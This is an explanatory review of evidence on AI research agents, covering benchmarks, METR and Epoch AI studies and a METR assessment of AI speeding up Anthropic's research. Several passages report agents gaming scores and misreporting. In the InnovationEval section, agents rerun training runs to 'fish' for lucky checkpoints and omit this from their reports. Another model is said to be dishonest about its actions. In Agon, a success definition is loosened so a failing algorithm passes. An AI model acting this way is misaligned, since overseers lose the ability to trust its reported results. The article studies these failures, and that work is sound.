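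Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. Their co-authors also disagree about what went wrong, as some think the agents lacked creativity and others think they became locked into an early belief.

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the shadow evaluations on more papers, with better scaffolds and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would allow a comparison between model generations. Fable 5 complicates that comparison because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and the team was still seeking fuller access. Epoch AI's tests cover some newer models, but the tasks are different.

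### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, published in October 2026, tests whether an agent can match a discovery that people have already made. The agent has to invent a technique for post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human result to match is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

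Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI scored them by how much of SDPO's improvement they achieved:

share of gains = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from outside the method. At similar training times, the legitimate part reached 15%, and it seems to have come from earlier techniques the model already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. If Epoch AI used the public version of Fable 5, Anthropic's restrictions may have held it back.

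The illegitimate part came from random differences between nearly identical training runs, which both agents repeated when they stopped making progress. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its report.

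Epoch AI also tested newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of memorizing it. Their task was mainly to implement a known idea, but they still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, and its report did not mention the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. Fable 5 also failed to match the original result when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

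Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that we know works, whereas in the shadow evaluations we don't know whether the abandoned ideas work. Either its implementation had a fault or its experiments were misleading. GPT-5 had a similar problem on ResearchGym, so carrying out a known idea was still an obstacle for newer models.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although progress has been exceptionally fast. Their evidence comes from one innovation, SDPO, which is a published success from a field in which many people try many ideas. This made it a demanding target, because one agent with one budget was being compared with an idea that had succeeded where many others had not. An agent could miss that target and still be a useful researcher, but it would need to describe its results accurately, and neither agent did so.

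### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and designing research projects. Each model got about the same background as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

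*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear, than on work that called for judgment.

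The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. With mastered tasks removed, the kind of task that remains is more informative than the average.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round with six models, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings in their results.

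Anthropic's average score rose 17 points between the two rounds, about a month apart, while OpenAI's did not rise. This is weak evidence of progress because it is unclear whether the rounds used the same tasks, the same list of requirements and equally strict graders. If they did, the scores would be a rare direct measurement of progress on open-ended work from one release to the next. The averages also cover only 11 tasks. If all tasks counted equally, going from complete failure to complete success on one of them would raise a model's average by 9 points.

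The comparison within November is more reliable because both models were tested in the same round. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks but were 17 points apart on this work, so standard benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters for it.

### The four failures of 2024 in these studies

Debugging has improved most. Agents now fix the crashes and broken installations that stopped The AI Scientist, but they can still miss a badly designed experiment that runs without an error. In one of Epoch AI's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models. The numbers were real, and the agent could have traced them to its own setting, but no error alerted it to the problem.

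Earlier agents stopped or went in circles after a few hours. The agents in the shadow evaluations kept a project running for days and produced complete papers, but they still decided badly when to stop and how to divide a budget. People sometimes have to make up for this. According to a note beside GPT-5.5's results on the public *PostTrainBench* leaderboard, someone prompted the model to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. On open questions, more time does not fix the problem if the agent uses it to defend an unpromising result.

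Overclaiming has changed form, and how much remains seems to depend on the task. Kirgis and colleagues found no case in which the main agents hid or misrepresented results. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. GPT-5.6 Sol reported its negative finding honestly in the Codex repeat, but on InnovationEval the same model left out the reruns that had raised its score. Having a score to beat may have led it to cheat, although the two experiments also differed in their instructions and scaffolds, and there were too few runs to be sure. Where there was no score, the remaining problem was inflated conclusions, such as the TabPFN agent's claim that no useful signal exists. AutoResearchEval found such conclusions in most agents' papers.

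Poor exploration is the clearest example of a failure that persisted. The agents of 2024 tried too few ideas. The 2026 agents proposed several good ones, then rejected them on thin evidence or committed to the first that seemed to work. On TasteVal, where every submission gets a score, the best models chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. But with an open question, the agents had to decide for themselves what a result meant, and they took weak experiments at face value and did not return to the ideas they had dropped.

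## Why did some failures fade faster than others?

The failures that faded fastest are mostly those a program can detect. A crash produces an error message, an unfinished program fails its tests, and an invented number doesn't match the log. No program flags an inflated conclusion or a good idea that an agent dropped too early. The leading explanation is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks and gets a score for each attempt. It works best where a program can give the score.

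### How a score becomes a training signal

Suppose a developer wants a model to fix faulty programs. The model makes many attempts at each one, and a set of tests scores every attempt. Training then changes the model's weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. In its simplest form, the change to the weights θ is:

Δθ ∝ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is one attempt, Rᵢ is its score, b is the average score, and π(τᵢ) is the chance that the model produces that attempt. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. If three attempts out of ten fix the program, the average is 0.3, so the bracket is 0.7 for each success and −0.3 for each failure, and the update makes successes more likely and failures less likely. If all ten fail, every bracket is zero and the weights don't change.

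Research on open questions produces this kind of signal slowly. A task that takes ten minutes gives about 1,000 scores a week on one machine, while a week-long project gives one. That one score also covers hundreds of steps and doesn't show which of them contributed to the result.

The signal is also unreliable. If each reviewer picks the better of two research proposals 60% of the time, a developer would need about 65 reviewers, judging independently, for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time. Real reviewers may be about this accurate. Two such reviewers would agree on 52% of pairs, and Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers agreed on 53% before they discussed their scores.

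A developer could instead use a model as the judge, which is fast and cheap, but the trained model would then learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly. On MLR-Bench, two judges ranked the same two systems in opposite orders.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

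METR also added two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The bar is apparently lower than what METR would put to use. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

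The explanation predicts this pattern, but there are only two judgment tasks, and they differ from the coding tasks in more than how easy they are to check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The results show that models are weaker at judgment, but not that they are improving more slowly at it. METR measures progress on coding in hours and progress on judgment in steps on a rating scale, and going from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year could be fast. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

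Data from inside AI companies support this. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), an investor's analysis of figures from OpenAI and Google, puts the time horizon on real work at an 80% success rate at about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Benchmark estimates for comparable models were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

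Real work is often hard to check because the request is vague and the standards are unwritten, but the gap probably has other causes. An employee who knows the code finishes a job faster than an outsider, which shortens any time horizon measured by how long that employee takes. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from Epoch AI's general index, so they include conversion error.

### An experiment with smaller models

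The comparisons above can't separate training from everything else that changed between 2024 and 2026. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) came closer by changing only the training of small open-weight models.

Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 propose 1,000 machine learning topics, and a search found a real dataset for 914 of them. GPT-5 then wrote starting code and a scoring program for each topic. It tried every task and repaired or rewrote the ones that crashed, which left 555 working tasks. It then attempted each of these up to 256 times. Of the roughly 34,000 recorded runs, they kept about 17,000 good ones and trained the small models to imitate them.

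The table compares Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) before and after training. Each model attempted each of MLGym's 13 tasks three times. The scores are averages over the three attempts, and the counts of valid runs are totals across the tasks.

| Model size | MLGym score | MLGym runs with a valid solution | MLAgentBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
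| 4 billion | 0.91 → 0.96 | 17 → 30 of 36 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
| 8 billion | 0.89 → 0.97 | 21 → 38 of 39 | 0.04 → 0.22 |
| 14 billion | 0.93 → 0.98 | 29 → 38 of 39 | 0.13 → 0.42 |

The counts for the smallest model cover 12 of the 13 tasks.

Cai and colleagues also sorted the failed runs into six types. Before training, the models mostly failed by getting stuck in editing loops, making changes that didn't help until they ran out of steps. The AI Scientist did much the same in 2024. After training, the models left these loops and tried something else, and their main failure became submitting an answer in the wrong format. Larger commercial models also avoided the loops but often scored lower than the starting code.

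The same model ran with and without the training, so a better scaffold or a larger budget can't explain the change. But the gains were uneven. The smallest model's accuracy on a language task fell from 83% to 54%, and scores on MLAgentBench varied a lot between attempts.

Cai and colleagues relied on an automatic score even though they did not use reinforcement learning. They tried several ways of choosing which GPT-5 runs to imitate, and keeping only those that beat the starting code worked best. Without a scoring program, they would have needed people to read 34,000 runs.

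Only 6 of the 555 training tasks were fairly similar to any test task on a measure of textual similarity, and none were very similar. The models practiced MLGym's format during training, which may explain part of their gains on MLGym. It can't explain their gains on MLAgentBench, which uses different code and scoring.

The experiment shows that practice on scored tasks can remove a failure that was common in 2024. It doesn't show that the score was necessary, because Cai and colleagues never trained a model on tasks without one. The small models also learned from a teacher that rarely got stuck in loops, so the experiment can't show how GPT-5 learned to avoid them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method teaches agents to carry out and refine work but does not directly train exploration or originality.

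### Checkable work that did not speed up

If checkability were the whole explanation, we would expect fast progress wherever a program can give a score. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of a recent speedup in three of four measures of AI ability: its general index of benchmarks, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The data fit best when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had their own trend, two to three times as steep as that of other models. Epoch AI noted that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers.

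The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speedup, although a program scores it too. Models write code for machine learning problems, but they get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this setup. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a small change could have gone undetected.

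Time horizons show a similar pattern. In its January note, METR reported that horizons in mathematics are fairly close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes. It is easy to check whether the coffee is ready, but hard for a developer to collect thousands of attempts at making it. So for failures to fade quickly, a task needs to be easy to repeat as well as easy to check, and the model needs to be able to see what it is working on.

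Two failures also lasted although a program could have caught them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and comparing its reports with the log would reveal this. Claude Opus stopped early on OWE-Bench, even though longer runs raised the score. Developers can use such checks to train a failure away, but they have other goals and may choose not to. Rewarding a model only for finishing its tasks could even make its reports less truthful, if a false report of success sometimes earns the reward.

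### Hard-to-check work that improved

Work that is hard to check also improved in some cases. When maintainers reviewed code for METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains over Claude Opus 4 came mainly from code quality, which ordinary tests don't measure. Performance on METR's evaluation-design task also improved in one year. Training on checkable tasks may improve other work as a side effect, or developers may have found ways to score quality, for example with model judges, but outsiders can't tell which.

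Progress on hard-to-check work may also be easy to overlook. One researcher asked 12 OpenAI models released over three years, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment on AI debate, giving each model three attempts. In the experiment, a small neural network had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

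Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to produce a working experiment, while most attempts from GPT-5 onward succeeded. The researcher also counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met, and that number had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could build neither half of the experiment correctly. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders, and o1 was the first to build a real version of the game. Then o3 and GPT-4.1 wrote code that looked mostly right but had small errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners.

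The researcher argues that a task can look impossible to check because current models are too far from solving it. In 2023, a scoring program for this experiment could have distinguished almost nothing, since nearly every attempt was badly wrong. Every bracket in the formula above would have been close to zero. Once models could produce partly working versions, the same 14 requirements separated good attempts from bad ones.

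This is a good reason not to read "no useful evaluation designs" as "no progress". The 14 requirements could be written only after the experiment was published, so this is weaker evidence about open research, where the answers aren't known yet. The 2018 paper was also probably in the newer models' training data, so some of the improvement may come from better recall.

### A search for simpler explanations in METR's data

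If being easy to check makes a task easier for agents, the effect might show up within METR's own tasks. Another analysis looked for it in METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 features. They included whether the agent could cheaply check its score, whether it could improve in small steps, and whether it needed a new idea. The analysis then calculated how much better or worse models did on each task than its length would predict:

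residual = observed success rate − σ(β · (log h − log t))

The second term is the success rate that METR's time horizon curve predicts. The analyst averaged the residuals of Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and looked for features that were associated with high averages.

The three features that the analyst had named beforehand as most promising all had small effects, and one effect was in the wrong direction. In the wider set, the only feature to reach statistical significance was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it did so barely, on only one of three measures.

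The result is limited evidence against the checkability explanation because a program can score every task in the suite, so the comparison can't show how checkable tasks differ from uncheckable ones. It does count against a more detailed version of the explanation, in which small differences in how easily an agent can check its work make large differences to its success. That evidence is also limited, because the grades were rough and GPT-5.4 had to reduce complicated tasks to yes-or-no answers. The analyst still believes that agents' abilities are uneven, and guesses that they do best on tasks that resemble their training and allow step-by-step improvement.

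### Rival causes

**Larger budgets** could make some failures fade faster than others, even without any change in training. Suppose an agent solves a task in 20% of its attempts. If a program can check the solutions, ten attempts give an 89% chance of success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the agent has no way to tell which attempt is right, it has to pick one at random, and its chance stays at 20%. Evaluators gave agents much more time and money in 2026 than in 2024, which alone would have improved results more on checkable tasks than on others.

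In the shadow evaluations, an extra day without a reliable score rescued neither paper, which fits this account. But a visible score doesn't explain all the progress between model generations, because Opus 5.0 kept its large lead over Opus 4.5 when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on some TasteVal tasks.

**Better scaffolds** matter too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in everyday use between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex. On CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold nearly doubled one model's score. But METR's move to new evaluation software for its time horizon tasks in January 2026 explained only a small part of the change in its estimates, and on MLE-bench a newer scaffold helped o1-preview only a little. Scaffolds tend to help most where a program can check the work, since much of what they do is run code, return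 the errors and let the model try again.

**General gains from scale** come from training larger models on more data. They should improve most abilities at once, so they are a good candidate to explain the progress on hard-to-check work, but on their own they don't explain why that work lags. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that METR's time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, falling to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The doubling time is now about 110 days (3.6 months). Developers had scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal by August 2025, and some people expected a sudden jump on easily checked programming tasks. Greenblatt saw faster progress but no very large jumps.

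A steady acceleration is more consistent with reinforcement learning being one of several causes than with a single dominant cause. Epoch AI could not separate their effects, because developers increased reinforcement learning, gave models more computation per answer and introduced long written reasoning within a few months of one another.

**Training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks** is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because automatic scoring makes such training easier. METR has suggested that agents may do better on MirrorCode than on METR's time horizon tasks because MirrorCode has a precise specification, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both. *How to game the METR plot* raises the possibility that low scores on METR tasks of two to four hours reflect Anthropic's reluctance to train its models on cybersecurity. If so, a model's strengths and weaknesses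 partly reflect what its developer chose to train it on.

The two explanations make different predictions about new kinds of work. If reinforcement learning on scored tasks teaches general habits, such as testing an assumption before building on it, those habits should also appear in work that isn't scored, but they should not if it mostly teaches the tasks themselves. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on scored research tasks and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then giving both an open question in the same scaffold. Blind human graders would compare the resulting papers. Only the companies have frontier models at the right stage of training for this, and none appears to have published such a comparison.

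## Do the surviving failures show a lack of general intelligence or gaps that can be fixed?

The newest agents still overstate their conclusions, drop ideas too early and miss faults. They may fail in all three ways because they lack one general ability that good researchers have, or each failure may have its own cause and fix.

People define general intelligence in many ways. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as an AI being as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and judges Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. The dispute over research agents is narrower, because an agent could meet that definition and still lack an ability that research needs.

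### What each hypothesis predicts

If the surviving failures all come from one missing general ability, they should last or fade together, appear in every developer's models, and persist despite training aimed at any one of them. If they are separate gaps, they should fade at different times, vary between developers, and be fixable with specific training or tools.

The first hypothesis, that agents lack general intelligence, fits the evidence poorly if it is meant to explain all the failures of 2024. Agents learned to debug but kept exaggerating, and the best models nearly stopped inventing results while weaker ones did not. A defender can reply that the missing ability is judging one's own work without an external score, and that debugging never depended on it. That version fits the record much better, but it took shape after the results were in, so it deserves less credit for fitting them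 than a prediction made in 2024 would.

The second hypothesis can also explain why several failures have lasted together, since developers have little to train against when no program can score the work. Training does seem to close gaps when a program can score it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes synthetic data (training examples that models generate) as fairly effective on verifiable tasks.

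The fact that these failures survived together therefore can't settle the question, but fixing one of them could. Suppose a developer trained a model to write only conclusions that its experiments support. If the model then also noticed more silent faults and tested its ideas more fairly, the failures probably had a common source. If only its conclusions improved, the failures were separate. If nothing improved, either the missing ability resists training or the training was poor. In the ML-AutoResearch experiment, training did stop small models from getting stuck in editing loops, but a program can detect that failure.

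### How much should a failure's survival count?

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. If a general ability is missing, a given failure has a 90% chance of surviving each new model generation. If the failure is a separate gap, the chance is 60%, since developers need time to close it. The reader updates with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if one ability is missing / chance of the evidence if the gaps are separate)

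Suppose a failure has a 90% chance of surviving each generation if it comes from a missing ability, and a 60% chance if it comes from a fixable gap. Its chance of surviving three generations is then 73% (0.9³) in the first case and 22% (0.6³) in the second. If it does survive all three, a reader who started at even odds would favor a missing ability by about 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

How much evidence a second and third surviving failure add depends on why they survived. If a general ability is missing, all three failures survive together, and the chance stays at 73%. If the gaps are separate and independent, the chance that all three survive is 1% (0.22³). But if the failures last because nobody can score them, they also survive together, and the chance stays at 22%.

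| What the reader sees after three generations | Chance if one ability is missing | Chance if the gaps are separate | Belief in a missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure survives | 73% | 22% | 77% |
| Three survive, with independent causes | 73% | 1% | 99% |
| Three survive, and all are hard to score | 73% | 22% | 77% |
| Three survive, and a shared cause is as likely as not | 73% | 11% | 87% |
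| Three hard-to-score failures survive and a fourth failure fades | 7% | 17% | 30% |

The last row is based on the assumption that, if an ability is missing, there is only a 10% chance that the fourth failure fades while the others last. In the real record, debugging faded while other failures lasted. A reader who counts debugging as a symptom of a missing ability ends up thinking a missing ability is less likely than they did at the start. A reader who decides that debugging was never a symptom stays at 77%, but should have started below 50%, because that narrower hypothesis was chosen to fit the record.

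Model generations are not independent either. If no developer tried to fix a failure, it would probably survive under both hypotheses, so its survival would be almost no evidence for either. Outsiders rarely know what developers have tried to fix, so readers have good reason to update their beliefs less than the example suggests.

### A missing ability to check one's own work

Fei and colleagues come closest to arguing that the surviving failures show a lack of general intelligence, because they blame most of those in AutoResearchEval on the missing metacognitive loop. All eight models showed the same patterns, as a common cause would predict. But in most runs the agents noticed a serious flaw and still left it in the paper.

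Mollick describes nearly the reverse with Fable 5.2. He asked the model to recreate a 1941 course by the poet W. H. Auden, with its 6,000 pages of reading, in a fun and engaging way. The model first built an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. After he complained, it built a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes but had noticed none of them itself. Mollick could not tell whether this was a weakness of the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted.

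The agents in the shadow evaluations noticed flaws in their work but responded to their AI referee's many criticisms only with caveats. Fable 5.2 had not noticed the flaws in its work, but acted on them at once after Mollick's feedback. A single missing ability would have to explain both. The difference may be that Mollick told the model what kind of result he wanted, whereas the referee only identified what was wrong and left the agents to think of something better. If so, noticing a flaw, deciding to fix it and knowing what to replace it with are three skills, and current agents are weak at different ones in different settings.

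### Failures that no agent in the system can see

A second agent might catch what the first one misses. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system, Agon, in which 18 agent roles run many research projects at once. In the experiment stage, a "scientist" agent plans and interprets, "coder" agents write and run the code, and an "auditor" looks for faults in the plan, the code and the results. A separate reviewer then judges the whole project. Critics start with a fresh memory and, where possible, run on a different model. Over three months, the system went through thousands of these rounds in more than ten scientific fields, and people wrote none of the code.

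Sun and colleagues list 22 kinds of failure that turned up. They call a failure visible if it announces itself, for example through a crash log, and partially visible if a fresh agent reading all the files would find it without special instructions. They call it invisible if only a human scientist who knows the field could find it. Counting their list by visibility and by the least effort that repairs each failure gives this table:

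| What the repair takes | Visible | Partially visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to one agent's instructions | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A loop in which agents check each other | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A loop plus help from a person | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A standard sentence that a person can reuse | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| New instructions from a person each time | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| New instructions and constant human watching | 0 | 0 | 4 |

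Ten of the 22 failures need only new instructions, a checking loop or a reusable sentence, so they look like separate gaps. In one familiar case from ResearchGym, an agent submits a job that should take five hours, the job crashes after five seconds, and the agent does not check on it until the five hours are up.

The four failures in the bottom row are better evidence for a missing ability. In a robotics project, a trained policy never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, but the system recorded every attempt as a normal completion. It also accepted videos in which objects floated and grippers closed on empty air. In another project, the reward in a search algorithm had the wrong sign, so the search kept expanding its worst option. When asked why the results were poor, the system gave a plausible account of how the algorithm explores but never checked the reward values. Adding auditor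 agents did not help in such cases because they missed the same problems.

Sun and colleagues call the invisible failures with no known repair the "silent quadrant", and argue that a human scientist is irreplaceable there for now. They attribute these failures to the models and expect the boundary to recede as models improve, so their claim that humans are irreplaceable still allows for them all to fade.

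The classification by Sun and colleagues also calls for caution because it is based on their own experience of running the system. They do not report how often each failure occurred or which models were involved, though Agon can run on models from at least five developers. They also do not describe a test with planted faults, which would show whether agents in general miss a failure or only the agents they had set up. Some failures lasted because no agent was assigned to look for them. In one case, the system made a failing algorithm succeed by loosening the definition of success to accept a tracking error of five meters. No agent was responsible for checking whether the new definition made sense, which is a gap in the scaffold that someone could try to fill.

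Their two summaries also differ on half of the six entries in the silent quadrant. One of these is premature abandonment, where an agent gives up on an idea after one negative result. The longer inventory lists it as visible and repairable with a checking loop. The difference matters because premature abandonment was among the clearest failures in the shadow evaluations, but the published material does not settle which classification is right.

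### Kapoor and Narayanan on open-ended research

In the shadow evaluations led by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering but could not answer the research questions. Readers could easily take that result as a sign that agents lack general intelligence.

But Narayanan, commenting on an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research work AI now does, grants that agents' limits in creativity and judgment could soon disappear. He argues that even without those limits, automating tasks would not bring a runaway acceleration. In his view, people can give an AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and they keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to write down but still essential.

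He points to software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He also cites what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers become more productive while science as a whole slows down by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers all rely on similar models and their ideas converge.

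One reply is that AI companies are unusually good at measuring progress in their own product. If AI only made researchers feel busier, the companies' models would not improve any faster. METR tested this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up a leading developer. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR did not ask to test the unreleased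 models and was not given access to them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
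|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. On it, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that METR thought most alternative analyses fit the data about equally well.

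The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its abilities, which would make its recent rise look too steep. Its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025. Many of the benchmarks are close to saturated, which adds to the uncertainty.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much was due to AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

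Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of particular bottlenecks was also redacted.

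METR disclosed other limits too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. It went against what people at METR had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows these trends, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's private figures also supported the estimate. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its private report gave a central estimate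 just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a doubling implies about general ability

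METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. If METR is right on both counts, AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at a leading developer before it could do the most important work alone, so a large speedup does not require a general ability to do research.

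The assessment is much less useful for deciding whether such an ability is missing, because the index consists of tasks with clear answers and the surviving failures occur mostly where there are none. A model could improve on the index twice as fast and still exaggerate as often as before. That is consistent with both hypotheses, so in the example's terms the evidence multiplies the odds by a number close to 1. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises the same doubt about complex real-world work, and Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own finding that AI capabilities had accelerated.

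A doubling could still be indirect evidence that AI isn't missing an ability, if it implies that AI already does much of researchers' thinking. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, makes a version of this argument.

### Cotra and the AI Futures Project on fast progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve through better algorithms, which researchers work on, and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to more than double for total progress to double. If algorithms used to add a to yearly progress and compute added c, algorithms must now add 2(a + c) − c, or 2a + c. That is 2.5 times the old rate if c is half of a, and 3 times if they are equal, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

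Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labor and on the computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doing research 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. She raises this to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times in informal polls, which is close to her estimate, but they voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

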